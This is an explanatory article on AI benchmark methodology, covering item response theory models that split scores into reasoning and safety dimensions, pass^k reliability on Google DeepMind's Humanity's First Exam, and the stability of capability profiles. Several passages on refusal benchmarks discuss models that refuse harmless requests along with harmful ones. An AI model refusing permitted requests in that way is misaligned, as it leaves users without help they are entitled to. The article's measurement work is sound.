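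- Model A: 2 × (2 − 1) + 0.5 × (0 − 0) = 2, so its chance of success is 88%.
- Model B: 2 × (0 − 1) + 0.5 × (2 − 0) = −1, so its chance of success is 27%.

Model B is the safer of the two but will usually fail this question, because it depends mostly on reasoning. The model's strength in safety only partly makes up for its weakness in reasoning.

The two difficulties affect the result only through their weighted sum, here 2 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 2. Difficulties of 0 and 4 would give the same sum and the same predicted answers. A question's overall difficulty can therefore be estimated from the data, but its difficulty on each dimension cannot.

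### Two dimensions from 34,000 questions

Ai2 analyzed the answers of 100 open-weight models (models that anyone can download) to more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks. Six benchmarks test general reasoning, and the other ten come from the safety tests for Ai2's Olmo 3 models. Ai2 did not specify in the program which abilities each benchmark was meant to measure. The program found two main dimensions, which Ai2 interpreted as general reasoning and safety. Ai2 got the same two each time it repeated the analysis from scratch.

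The table shows how closely scores on some of the benchmarks correlate with each dimension:

| Benchmark | What it is meant to test | Reasoning | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Questions from 14 subjects | 0.97 | −0.21 |
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 0.70 | −0.41 |
| HarmBench | Refusing harmful requests | 0.32 | −0.90 |
| StrongReject | Refusing harmful requests | −0.16 | −0.84 |
| XSTest | Refusing harmful requests but not harmless ones | 0.46 | −0.53 |
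| BBQ | Avoiding social stereotypes | 0.85 | −0.06 |
| WMDP | Lacking dangerous knowledge | −0.89 | 0.21 |

The minus signs for HarmBench and StrongReject are odd, since Ai2 associates strong performance on such tests with safety. The safety axis probably came out reversed, with the safest models at the low end. This is possible because the equation gives the same predictions if the sign of every ability, difficulty and discrimination on one dimension is flipped.

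Ai2 does not explain the signs, and they could mislead readers. If the axis is reversed, the −0.41 for MATH means that models better at mathematics tend to be safer, but a reader who took the column heading literally would conclude the opposite.

### Inside BBQ, WMDP and HarmBench

One BBQ question describes a grandfather and grandson trying to book an Uber. It tests for prejudice about age, but a model also has to keep track of who is who and reason from the evidence given. A model can therefore fail because it relied on a stereotype, mixed up the two people, or reasoned poorly from the evidence.

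Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion about BBQ from different data in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. They ranked 53 models on 56 benchmarks, and the ranking by BBQ accuracy agreed more closely with rankings on reasoning tests than with those on other bias tests. They also found that companies often report BBQ accuracy as the only bias result for new models, so better reasoning could be mistaken for reduced bias.

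Neither analysis rules out that BBQ's questions can detect bias, because a bias shared by all the models would lower every score without appearing in the correlations.

WMDP tests knowledge that could help someone misuse a biological agent or break into a computer system. In Ai2's scoring, a model does well by refusing or failing to provide this knowledge, so scores fall as reasoning ability rises. Whether that makes WMDP a poor safety test depends on the definition of safety, because a model that knows nothing about dangerous viruses is less useful to an attacker even if it is willing to help. But an average safety score that includes WMDP rewards models for ignorance as well as good behaviour.

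HarmBench contains three kinds of request. Standard requests ask directly for something harmful, such as a phishing email, and contextual requests add background material for the model to use. Copyright requests ask for copyrighted text, such as the lyrics of "What a Wonderful World". Ai2 found that the first two kinds were associated with safety, while the copyright requests were associated more with general reasoning.

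Stewart and colleagues used 81 models and 398 questions from HarmBench to estimate a separate ability for each kind of request. The abilities for standard and contextual requests correlated at 0.79, but the copyright ability correlated with them at only 0.45 and 0.60. The researchers attribute this to memorisation, arguing that whether a model can reproduce a text depends mostly on whether it memorised the text in training. A model that never learned a song's lyrics can pass even if it doesn't refuse to provide them.

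BenchMIRT could help test this explanation. Larger models usually reason better and memorise more, so copyright scores should fall as reasoning improves, as WMDP scores do. Ai2 reports that the copyright requests lean towards reasoning but doesn't say whether scores rise or fall as reasoning improves.

Combining different kinds of request can also create misleading differences between companies. Stewart and colleagues compared OpenAI and Anthropic models with the same overall refusal ability and found 13 questions that the two companies' models passed at clearly different rates. Only one remained when they instead matched models by ability on the relevant kind of request. Part of that drop may be artificial, because the narrower abilities were inferred from the same questions, so matching on them could have hidden real differences between the companies.

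### Naming and turning the axes

Besides naming the dimensions, analysts have to decide which way the axes point, because the answers alone don't determine this. In the example of models A and B, turning both axes by 45 degrees replaces reasoning and safety with two new abilities, (reasoning + safety) / √2 and (reasoning − safety) / √2.

| | Reasoning | Safety | New axis 1 | New axis 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
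| Model A's ability | 2 | 0 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| Model B's ability | 0 | 2 | 1.41 | −1.41 |
| Question's discrimination | 2 | 0.5 | 1.77 | 1.06 |

On either pair of axes, multiplying each ability by the discrimination below it and adding the results gives 4 for model A and 1 for model B. Subtracting the question's overall difficulty of 2 leaves 2 and −1, which correspond to the same chances of success as before, 88% and 27%.

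Yet the profiles look different. On the original axes, model A reasons well but has a low safety ability. On the new axes, the two models are equal on an ability that someone might call "overall quality", and differ only in whether they lean towards reasoning or safety. More questions of any kind would not show which description is right, because both always predict the same answers.

Analysts therefore choose the axes by convention. *A Measurement Perspective on Benchmarking LLM-Generated Text Detectors using Item Response Theory* (2026) rotates them after fitting the model, to make the dimensions easier to interpret. In one analysis, *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) prevents the axes from rotating by constraining some of the discriminations in advance. Either method can produce the same axes every time, so although Ai2's repeated runs are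 good evidence that its procedure is stable, they don't show that "safety" and "general reasoning" are the only sensible way to divide the results.

Such stability is not guaranteed, especially with few questions. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) reports two-dimensional fits on 15 small benchmarks, and separate runs disagreed on 14 of them. Some of the disagreement may come from runs that reached flipped or rotated versions of the same solution. Ai2 had far more questions, which makes the models' abilities easier to estimate.

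An alternative is to name the abilities first and assign each question to one of them. Stewart and colleagues compared the two approaches on HarmBench by hiding a fifth of the answers and predicting them. They measured the error by log-loss, which penalises a prediction for giving a low probability to what actually happened:

| How the researchers chose the abilities | Number of abilities | Log-loss (lower is better) |
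|---|---|---|
| One ability, with a floor for guessing | 1 | 0.322 |
| Inferred from the answers | 2 to 10 | 0.282 to 0.287 |
| One for each kind of request | 3 | 0.258 |
| One for each subject, such as cybercrime or harassment | 7 | 0.255 |

A forecaster who always gave the actual outcome a probability of 72% would get a log-loss of 0.322, and one who always gave it 77% would get 0.258. The version with abilities named in advance predicted best, even though it allows each question to depend on only one ability. With only 81 models, the less restricted versions probably fitted some of the noise in the answers. This is a good reason to use inferred dimensions mainly to find out whether one score is enough, and then to test named abilities against them.

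### Six reasoning tests and ten safety tests

Ai2 acknowledges that a different set of benchmarks could produce different dimensions. A set with only six reasoning tests and ten safety tests could hardly have revealed a separate ability for spatial reasoning or long-term memory.

Even "safety" is probably too broad a name for the second dimension, and "refusal" would be more accurate. The six benchmarks most closely tied to it, with absolute correlations of at least 0.84, mainly test whether a model refuses harmful requests, including requests disguised to get around its training. A model that refused everything would be useless but would do very well on most of these tests. On WildJailbreak, where 2,000 of the 2,250 prompts are harmful, it would score 89% if every prompt counted equally.

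Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found more than one dimension within safety. They analysed 134 models on eight safety benchmarks and included no reasoning tests. One factor explained 47% of the variance in the models' abilities, and three explained 77%. They named the three factors: refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. Truthfulness and refusal strictness were almost uncorrelated (0.01). The researchers could not settle whether there are two factors or three, and they describe the names as summaries of which benchmarks go together, not as proven abilities.

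The two studies also differ on harmless requests that look harmful. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, so a test of answering harmless requests was at the opposite end of the refusal factor. Ai2 found that results on WildJailbreak's harmless prompts were more closely related to general reasoning. The studies used different prompts, but the choice of benchmarks may also matter, because a reasoning dimension is unlikely to appear in a set with no reasoning tests.

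The results of Desai and colleagues suggest that BenchMIRT's safety dimension is more likely to split than its reasoning dimension if Ai2 adds benchmarks. Safety tests with the same label often agreed only weakly with one another, so a wider choice of them would probably split the safety dimension. Rankings on tests of knowledge, reasoning and other capabilities often agreed as closely across categories as within them, so more tests of this kind might leave the reasoning dimension intact.

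### Predictions and shorter tests

BenchMIRT can also predict how a model would answer a question it hasn't tried. Ai2 reports that 79% of these predictions were right, compared with 70% for a method that assumes a model does about as well on each question as on the whole benchmark.

The nine-point gain doesn't show that two abilities predict better than one, because the simpler method doesn't account for differences in question difficulty. A single-ability method that does, such as Ai2's *Fluid Benchmarking*, would be a better comparison. Ai2 also found that the average score was slightly better than BenchMIRT at ranking models by their performance on held-out questions, so someone who wants only a ranking has little reason to use BenchMIRT.

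The predictions also require other models' answers to the same question, which are used to estimate its difficulty and discriminations. By contrast, ADeLe's assessor needs only the question's demand levels.

BenchMIRT's estimates for single questions can be used to shorten tests. Ai2 kept the questions that best separated strong models from weak ones, while preserving a mix of easy and hard questions. A tenth of the questions, about 3,400, generally gave nearly the same results for the models' reasoning or safety as the full set. Using half of the full set often gave even closer results.

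Fonseca Rivera and colleagues went much further, with a 25-question test for each of their three abilities. They tried these tests on models they had not used to choose the questions:

| Ability | Correlation with the full ranking, chosen questions | Correlation with the full ranking, random questions |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Truthfulness | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| Contextual harm | 0.89 | 0.87 |

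Choosing the questions carefully helped a lot for truthfulness but only slightly for the other two. Much of the saving comes from benchmarks having more questions than a rough ranking requires.

Another problem with selecting questions by their estimated discrimination is that some estimates will be high by luck. BenchMIRT estimates each question's difficulty and discriminations from at most 100 answers. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) simulated this kind of data in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* and found that methods fast enough for large benchmarks can give unreliable estimates when there are few models.

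Fonseca Rivera and colleagues measured the effect by splitting their models into two halves. The 25 HarmBench questions with the highest discrimination in one half kept only 38% of that discrimination in the other. Adding assumptions that ruled out extreme values raised the figure to 76%. Ai2 chose its questions from the same benchmarks it had used to train BenchMIRT, so its shortened tests may work less well on new models, particularly since all 100 models in the study date from March 2025 or earlier.

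## Humanity's First Exam and success on every attempt

Most benchmarks give a model one attempt at each question, so they can't show whether it would succeed again or on a slightly different version. Someone who gives a model the same routine task a thousand times needs to know both. On 24 November 2026, Google DeepMind released a test of both, *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026). Its 544 simple questions cover 20 subcategories, from basic arithmetic to counting objects in a picture.

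### Families of four questions

The team collected social media posts that showed new models making elementary mistakes. It used these and other simple questions to list 23 narrow skills, then wrote new questions for each. A question had to be easy to explain, solvable without expert knowledge, and surprising for a leading model to get wrong. Five models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI then tried each question four times, and the team kept only questions that produced at least one wrong answer.

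Each of these questions became the seed of a family. The team wrote variations that changed names, clause order or picture layout but were meant to keep the same logic and difficulty. Each variation also had to cause an error in at least one model, this time from a panel of seven. Four people tried every seed without a calculator or other tools, and the team kept a family only if at least three of them solved it. An audit then removed 115 more families because of ambiguous questions, wrong answers or variations that changed the task. This left 136 of the 315 families, each with one seed and three variations. Three subcategories lost all their families. The questions in 79 of the remaining families include images, and the other 57 families are text only.

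Google DeepMind has published 28 of the families. One of them is about coloured letters in pictures:

| Question | What the model has to name | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Seed | The colour of the second letter of each word, skipping one-letter words | Red, green, purple, orange, green, red |
| Variation 1 | The colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign | Green, yellow, white, blue, blue |
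| Variation 2 | The colour of every vowel in a phrase | Red, blue, green, black |
| Variation 3 | The colour of the second consonant of each word on a whiteboard | Green, red, blue, green, blue |

All four people solved the seed. The family belongs to the colour identification subcategory, and the team wanted each seed to test a single skill. But a model that recognises colours perfectly could still fail by picking the wrong letter. The variations also differ a little in what they require, since finding the second consonant takes one more step than finding the third letter.

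### Counting every attempt

The test's strict measure comes from *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for customer service agents. Researchers already used pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. That measure suits programming, where automatic tests can pick out the answer that works. Yao and colleagues added pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed, because a company needs its agent to handle every customer correctly.

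If a model has a 97% chance of success on each attempt and the attempts are independent, its chance of succeeding on all four of four attempts is 0.97^4, or about 88.5%. For 16 attempts, the chance is about 61%.

Kelly and colleagues had each model answer every question six times. If c of the six answers are right, then:

pass@1 = c / 6

pass@4 = 1 − C(6 − c, 4) / C(6, 4)

pass^4 = C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

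C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a items, and is zero if b is larger than a. There are 15 ways to choose four of the six attempts. If five answers are right, five of those 15 sets contain only right answers, so pass^4 is 33%. Every set contains at least one right answer, so pass@4 is 100%.

| Right answers out of six | pass@1 | pass@4 | pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
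| 5 | 83% | 100% | 33% |
| 4 | 67% | 100% | 7% |
| 3 | 50% | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 33% | 93% | 0% |
| 1 | 17% | 67% | 0% |
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

These are estimates from only six attempts. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) notes that a perfect record over a few runs doesn't establish a success probability of one. A model with an 89% chance of success on each attempt would succeed on all six about half the time.

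Two further measures combine the four questions in a family:

family pass@4 = 1 − (1 − pass@4 for question 1) × … × (1 − pass@4 for question 4)

family pass^4 = (pass^4 for question 1) × … × (pass^4 for question 4)

Family pass^4 estimates the chance that 16 attempts, four on each question, all succeed. Family pass@4 estimates the chance that at least one of the 16 succeeds. Kelly and colleagues call the difference between them the family reliability gap. Suppose a model answers each of the four questions six times and gets 23 of the 24 answers right. Its family pass@4 is 100% and its family pass^4 is 33%, a gap of 67 points.

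### What a departure from independence reveals

Two models with the same average can fail in different ways. Suppose model A has a 97% chance of solving each of 100 questions, while model B always solves 97 of them and never solves the other three. Both score 97% on single attempts. Model A's pass^4 is 88.5% and its pass@4 is almost 100%, while both measures are 97% for model B. Users can learn not to give model B the three questions it fails, but model A could fail on any of the 100.

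*Measuring the Unmeasurable* proves that whenever the chance of success varies between tasks, pass^k is higher than the formula for independent attempts predicts, and pass@k is lower. The effect can be large. In tests by Yao and colleagues, GPT-4o solved about 61% of retail tasks on a single attempt, so eight independent attempts would all succeed about 2% of the time. The measured figure was about 25%, which means the model solved some tasks dependably and often failed others.

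### Results for 18 models

Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models without search or other tools. The table shows the top five and four others, each at its highest tested reasoning effort:

| Model | pass@1 | pass@4 | pass^4 | Family pass^4 | Family reliability gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 92.4% | 7.6 points |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 98.4% | 95.8% | 86.9% | 13.1 points |
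| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 97.9% | 95.6% | 85.8% | 14.2 points |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 98.0% | 94.9% | 83.4% | 16.6 points |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 97.0% | 93.8% | 80.5% | 19.5 points |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 95.3% | 91.5% | 73.7% | 26.3 points |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 94.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% | 36.2 points |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 85.4% | 60.9% | 25.6% | 73.0 points |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 83.6% | 52.6% | 18.6% | 80.1 points |

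The top five models score between 96% and 98% on single attempts (pass@1) but average 85.8% on family pass^4. Small differences on pass@1 become large ones on family pass^4. Claude Opus 5.5 is 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on pass@1 and 29.4 points behind on family pass^4. Some of this gap is due to refusals, which count as failures. Without them, Opus 5.5 would score about 67% on family pass^4. The margins of error for the top five are between four and seven points, so their exact order is uncertain.

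All 18 models score at least 98.5% on family pass@4. Kelly and colleagues conclude that leading models usually fail these tasks because they use their capabilities inconsistently, and rarely because they lack them. That conclusion is doubtful for the best model, GPT-6.2 Astra. Its pass@4 and pass^4 differ by only 0.4 points, so it is very consistent on any one question. It fails about 11 of the 544 questions nearly every time, and these account for most of its 7.6-point gap. Family pass@4 doesn't show such failures because a model gets credit for a family if it succeeds on any question in it. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite is much less consistent, with a 31-point difference between its pass@4 and pass^4. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall in family pass^4 comes from questions a model failed on all six attempts, and half from questions it failed on only some attempts.

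Kelly and colleagues also checked whether failures cluster in families, as they should if a model lacks the skill that a family tests. Gemini 4 Carbon's pass^4 is 93.8%. If its failures were independent across questions, its family pass^4 would be 0.938^4, or 77.4%. If every failing family failed on all four questions, its family pass^4 would be 93.8%. The measured value is 80.5%, close to what independent failures would produce. Among the top 12 models, most families with any failure have failures on only one question.

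However, different models often fail the same question. In one family of spatial questions, a single variation caused 78 failures in 108 attempts, while the other three together caused 11. Variations with the same logic are therefore not always equally hard for models. The particular picture or wording probably matters in a way that the subcategory's name doesn't capture. This limits how well a family can show whether a model has a skill.

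### Vision and reasoning time

Kelly and colleagues sort the 20 subcategories into four groups. Family pass^4 varies much more between the groups for some models than for others:

| Model | Mathematics and algorithms (40 families) | Reasoning and language (18) | Space and position (27) | Vision (51) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 98.3% | 88.9% | 90.1% | 90.2% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 97.5% | 83.3% | 86.4% | 77.3% |
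| Claude Fable 5.2 | 83.3% | 83.3% | 74.3% | 62.4% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 93.3% | 83.7% | 62.4% | 47.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 70.8% | 81.5% | 33.4% | 30.5% |

The team used Claude Fable 5.2 to classify the causes of wrong answers, and it attributed 73% to visual perception. Gemini 4 Carbon classified the same answers as a check and attributed 72% to perception. Questions with images make up 58% of the test, so a test with fewer images would produce a lower share. The most common mistakes were misjudging a position, direction or path (31% of all wrong answers) and miscounting objects (23%). In another 8% of wrong answers, the tested model accepted a false premise or solved the familiar version of a puzzle and missed a changed detail.

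People and models found different kinds of questions hard. On the seeds the team tried out, including those it later dropped, people were most accurate on vision (84%) and least accurate on mathematics and algorithms (76%). The models showed the opposite order on the final seeds, from 98% on mathematics and algorithms to 83% on vision. Only the order is comparable, because the sets of questions differ, but the reversal is still good evidence that the low vision scores reflect a weakness of these models and not just harder questions.

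More reasoning time helps mainly with text and symbols. Gemini 4 Carbon's family pass^4 rose from 63.1% at low effort to 80.5% at high effort. In mathematics and algorithms it rose from 55.1% to 97.5%, but in vision only from 66.8% to 69.9%. Averaged over the 18 models, extra effort added 28.5 points on following strict constraints and 1.9 on counting objects. This is probably because a model can catch mistakes in its own reasoning, but if it misreads an image, it keeps reasoning from the wrong facts.

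The benefit of more effort also varies between models. Claude Sonnet 5.5 gained 32.3 points at its highest effort setting, while Gemini 4 Neon scored about the same at both settings. Gemini 4 Hydrogen's vision score fell from 62.1% to 47.9%, though with only 51 families, some of that drop may be chance.

### Questions chosen because models fail them

The test doesn't measure how often a model will fail on ordinary requests, because the team kept only questions that had already caused a failure. Kelly and colleagues acknowledge this and point out that 16 of the 18 models came out after they had finished collecting questions. But answers from the tested models still influenced the audit and the choice of which variations to keep, and new models may share their predecessors' weaknesses. The panel of seven contained three Google models, three Anthropic models and only one from OpenAI, which could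 make the test slightly harder for Google's and Anthropic's newer models. This may partly explain why OpenAI has three of the top four places, though the results can't show how much it matters.

Future questions may have the same bias. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, reports that the launch included a three-week public contest with $50,000 in prizes for tasks that leading models still fail.

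The selection of questions also affects the profile. Each question was one that at least one older model had failed, so a high score in mathematics partly reflects how much models have improved at such questions since mid-2026. The percentages measure performance on this selected set rather than ability.

Most subcategories are too small to compare models. Half of the 20 subcategories have five families or fewer. Logical deduction and causal reasoning have only two each, so failing one family lowers the score by 50 points. Even the reasoning and language group has only 18 families, and GPT-6.2 Astra's score of 88.9% there has a 95% range from 72% to 100%.

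The test doesn't show that people are more reliable than the leading models, either. People answered 90.8% of the final seeds correctly, which is below the top models' single-attempt averages. They tried each seed only once and never saw the variations, so there is no human score for family pass^4. If their errors were independent, all 16 attempts would succeed about 21% of the time at that accuracy. The reviewer attributed nearly all the human errors to slips, such as leaving out a letter, which a calculator or a second look might often prevent.

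### An ability or a property of every ability

A profile could include consistency as a separate ability, next to reasoning or attention. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) treats consistency as independent of capability and measures it as the average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks, where p is the share of attempts at a task that succeed. A task scores 1 if the model always solves it or always fails it, and 0 if the model solves it half the time. GPT-6.2 Astra would therefore count as perfectly consistent on the questions it fails every time.

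Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models as agents on customer service tasks and on general tasks such as web research. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. A weak model can therefore be highly consistent in this sense, so consistency is of little use without the model's success rate.

Family pass^4 rewards only consistent success, which item response theory can model without a separate ability. On a curve with k = 1, a model has a 97% chance of solving an item when its ability is about 3.5 levels above the item's difficulty. For a 92% chance of 16 successes in a row, it needs about a 99.5% chance on each attempt, which requires a margin of about 5.3 levels. Family pass^4 therefore magnifies differences near the top of the curve, where average scores look almost the same.

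The results of Humanity's First Exam fit this account. Ranking the 18 models by pass@1 gives almost the same order as ranking them by family pass^4; only two pairs of adjacent models swap places. If consistency were largely separate from ability, the two rankings should differ more.

A model's repeated attempts differ more on longer tasks. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) reports results from 20 attempts at each of 507 business tasks. GPT-6 Astra ranked fifth on single attempts but second on succeeding all 20 times. Kimi-K3 solved 93.9% of the tasks at least once but only 17.6% on all 20 attempts. An agent makes more choices during a longer task, so there are more points where its attempts can diverge.

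Even then, a single consistency score would not show where a model is dependable. Claude Fable 5.1 passed 81.5% of the reasoning and language families on the strict measure but only 30.5% of the vision families. Reporting consistency for each ability would be more useful. For example, a profile could give the demand level at which a model succeeds 99% of the time as well as the level at which it succeeds half the time.

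## Whether a profile comes out the same when the test is repeated

A model that answers every question the same way each time can still get a different profile from a second test, because the second test may contain different questions. This affects profiles more than total scores. A total averages over all the questions, so good and bad luck mostly cancel out. A profile divides the same questions among several abilities, so each score is based on fewer questions, and readers then compare those scores with one another. Humanity's First Exam measures whether a model repeats its successes, which is different from whether a repeated test produces the same profile.

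### Standard errors and differences

Suppose a model gets 80% of 100 reasoning questions right. Another 100 questions of the same kind would give a slightly different score. The standard error is the typical size of this chance variation:

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

The standard error of a test score is √(p(1 − p) / n), where p is the share of right answers and n is the number of questions. When p(1 − p) is 0.16 and n is 100, the standard error is √(0.16 / 100) = 0.04, or 4 percentage points. About 95% of such tests would give a score within 8 points of the model's true success rate.

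If the model also takes 100 attention questions, each score has a standard error of about 4 points, so the standard error of the difference is √(4² + 4²), or 5.7 points. Suppose the model scores 83% on reasoning and 77% on attention. A model equally good at both would show a gap of at least 6 points in either direction about 29% of the time. These scores therefore don't justify calling the model stronger at reasoning than at attention.

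The problem grows with the number of abilities. If a model has a true success rate of 80% in each of ten domains and answers 100 questions in each, its best and worst scores will differ by about 12 points on average. A reader could easily mistake this gap for a jagged profile. The total score over all 1,000 questions has a standard error of only 1.3 points.

Comparing the profiles of several models raises a related problem. Psychometricians express reliability as a number from 0 to 1, the correlation between the results of two equivalent tests given to the same test-takers. For the difference between two scales whose scores vary equally widely, the formula is:

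reliability of the difference = (average reliability of the scales − their correlation) / (1 − their correlation)

If two scales each have a reliability of 0.9 and their correlation is 0.8, the difference between their scores has a reliability of only (0.9 − 0.8) / (1 − 0.8) = 0.5. Subtracting one score from the other removes most of what the scales have in common but leaves the errors of both. The sum of the two scores would have a reliability of 0.94.

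If the gap between models' reasoning and attention scores has a reliability of 0.5, half the variation in that gap between models is error. If scores follow a bell curve, a model that favours reasoning more than the average model does on one test would favour it less than average on an equivalent test about one time in three.

Correlations this high are common between AI benchmarks, and as the correlation between two scales approaches their reliability, the difference between their scores approaches pure noise. Sharma, Nadela and Matteson (2026), in *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset*, tested 29 models on part of Humanity's Last Exam, which sorts its questions into eight subject categories. The categories explained only 3.5% of the variance in the main patterns of right and wrong answers. The researchers conclude that the subject scores don't justify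 claims about separate capabilities.

### Confidence profiles of 33 models

*The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (Cacioli, 2026) measured how well models' confidence separates their right answers from their wrong ones. Each of 33 models answered up to 1,500 MMLU questions, 250 in each of six subject groups, and gave a confidence from 0 to 100 with each answer. A model's score for each group is its AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer had a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one.

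To estimate reliability, Cacioli split the questions into random halves and scored each half separately. The overall AUROC was fairly reliable, with a correlation of 0.87 between the halves across the models. For the six scores that make up a single model's profile, the median correlation was only 0.16. The gap between applied subjects, such as law and medicine, and the average of formal reasoning and natural science was also very unreliable, with a correlation of 0.25.

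Much of the instability comes from a shortage of wrong answers. An AUROC compares right answers with wrong ones, and the typical subject group had only 20 wrong answers. Of the 198 combinations of model and subject group, 28 had fewer than ten.

Averaging over all 33 models removed much of this noise. Confidence was most informative in applied subjects (0.75) and least informative in formal reasoning and natural science (both 0.66). Applied subjects ranked first in all 500 of Cacioli's random resamples of the questions. There is good evidence for this pattern in models generally, at least on MMLU, but not for any one model's profile.

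A longer test would make the profile more reliable. The reliability of 0.16 is for half the questions, and the standard correction for length raises it to 0.27 for the full test. By the same formula, a reliability of 0.8 would take a test nearly 11 times as long, or about 16,000 questions, but MMLU has only about 13,900 in these subjects. Using harder questions would be more efficient than adding more, because models would get more of them wrong.

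Cacioli presents Gemini 2.5 Pro as having a real difference between subjects. Its AUROC was 0.89 in applied subjects and 0.49 in natural science, and the 95% ranges didn't overlap. However, the science score is based on only seven errors, which probably all had the highest confidence. If so, resampling them can't account for errors made with lower confidence. One more error with very low confidence would raise the score to about 0.55, well above the stated range of 0.47 to 0.50.

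### GLM-5 after three months

The Atlas also includes a repeat of the same test. GLM-5, a Chinese model, had completed only 598 questions when its first run stopped. Three months later, Cacioli ran it again with the same prompt and settings. On the 598 shared questions, the two runs agreed on whether the answer was right 98.5% of the time, which means that only nine results changed. Yet the rank correlation between the two sets of six subject scores was 0.77:

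| Subject group | Errors, first run | AUROC, first run | Errors, second run | AUROC, second run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanities | 3 | 0.82 | 2 | 0.79 |
| Social and moral | 14 | 0.79 | 12 | 0.78 |
| Formal reasoning | 3 | 0.61 | 5 | 0.76 |
| Applied | 4 | 0.60 | 5 | 0.64 |
| Factual recall | 8 | 0.58 | 10 | 0.70 |
| Natural science | 3 | 0.56 | 4 | 0.71 |

The top three groups kept their order, but the order of the bottom three reversed. GLM-5's confidence appeared least informative in natural science in the first profile and in applied subjects in the second.

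Both figures can be true because the 98.5% covers all 598 questions, about 557 of which GLM-5 got right both times, while the AUROC depends heavily on the few wrong answers. The AUROC is the share of right answers that had a higher confidence than a given wrong answer, averaged over all the wrong answers (counting ties as half).

Suppose a subject group has three errors, and the shares of correct answers given higher confidence than each error are 90%, 60% and 30%. The AUROC is the average of these shares, 0.60. If the model later gives the third error much lower confidence, raising its share to 90%, the AUROC rises to 0.80 even though no answer has changed. GLM-5's confidence did change between runs, with a correlation of 0.71 across questions.

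Because the 0.77 correlation comes from only six subject groups, the true value could be anywhere from about zero to 0.97. The second run also reused the same questions, so it doesn't show how much the profile would change with new ones.

### Identical repeats and new questions

A test can give the same result every time and still be skewed by an unlucky choice of questions. In *The Metacognitive Probe*, Oliveira (2026) tested eight models on five tasks about judging their own knowledge and finding errors, with 10 to 24 questions per task. Some models produced identical output in 40 repeats, for a correlation of 1.00. The other models' answers varied, with a correlation of 0.93 over 120 repeats.

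Oliveira calls this code stability and acknowledges that it doesn't test whether the results would hold for an equivalent set of new questions. By this standard, even a one-question test would be perfectly reliable if each model always gave the same answer.

A revision of one task, a set of 20 questions about spotting faulty reasoning and unreliable sources, gives some idea of how new questions might change scores. Models' scores moved by up to 12 points between two versions recorded three days apart in April 2026. Judging by the published averages, Gemma 3 27B fell from 88 to 77, dropping from first place to sixth, while Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from 74 to 86, moving from sixth to joint first. The average over all eight models changed by less than one point, but the correlation between the two sets of scores was only about 0.3.

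Chance would produce changes of roughly this size. At 80% correct, a score on 20 questions has a standard error of 9 points, and the difference between two such scores has a standard error of about 13. The two versions weren't designed as equivalent tests, though, so changes in the task may explain some of the difference in scores.

The same doubt applies to Oliveira's main finding, a 47-point gap in Gemini 2.5 Flash's profile. Flash scored 88 on a task that checks whether confidence rises and falls with accuracy, but 41 on a similar task with 12 factual questions. It gave a confidence of 100 on 11 of the 12 and 95 on the other, even though it got four wrong. Repeating the same questions can't show whether Flash would be as overconfident about 12 other facts. The two tasks also use different scoring formulas, so it is unclear how large the gap is.

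### The API and the chat window

Researchers usually test a model through its API, the connection that lets other software send it requests, while most people use it through a chat website. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) compared the two routes for seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini between March and May 2026. They used nine benchmarks of 93 to 237 items each and sent every prompt five times by each route.

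The testers opened a new chat for every question, turned off memory and personalisation, and sent matching requests within seconds of each other. They also turned off web search or, if there was no setting for that, told the model not to use it.

Accuracy was 3.4 points higher through the API on average. Two runs of the same item agreed on whether the answer was right 96.9% of the time through the API and 94.8% through the chat website. These averages hide much larger changes in some profiles:

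| Model and route | HellaSwag | MMLU | WinoGrande | AITA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Thinking, API | 94.6% | 95.7% | 94.0% | 84.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking, chat | 94.0% | 91.8% | 75.0% | 75.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, API | 92.5% | 93.0% | 87.3% | 72.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, chat | 89.2% | 93.0% | 89.0% | 44.2% |

Through the API, GPT-5.4 did about equally well on WinoGrande and HellaSwag, which asks how a described scene continues, but on the chat website the two scores were 19 points apart. Claude Haiku lost 28 points on AITA and none on MMLU. A higher AITA score means a model sides less often with whoever is telling the story in a personal dispute.

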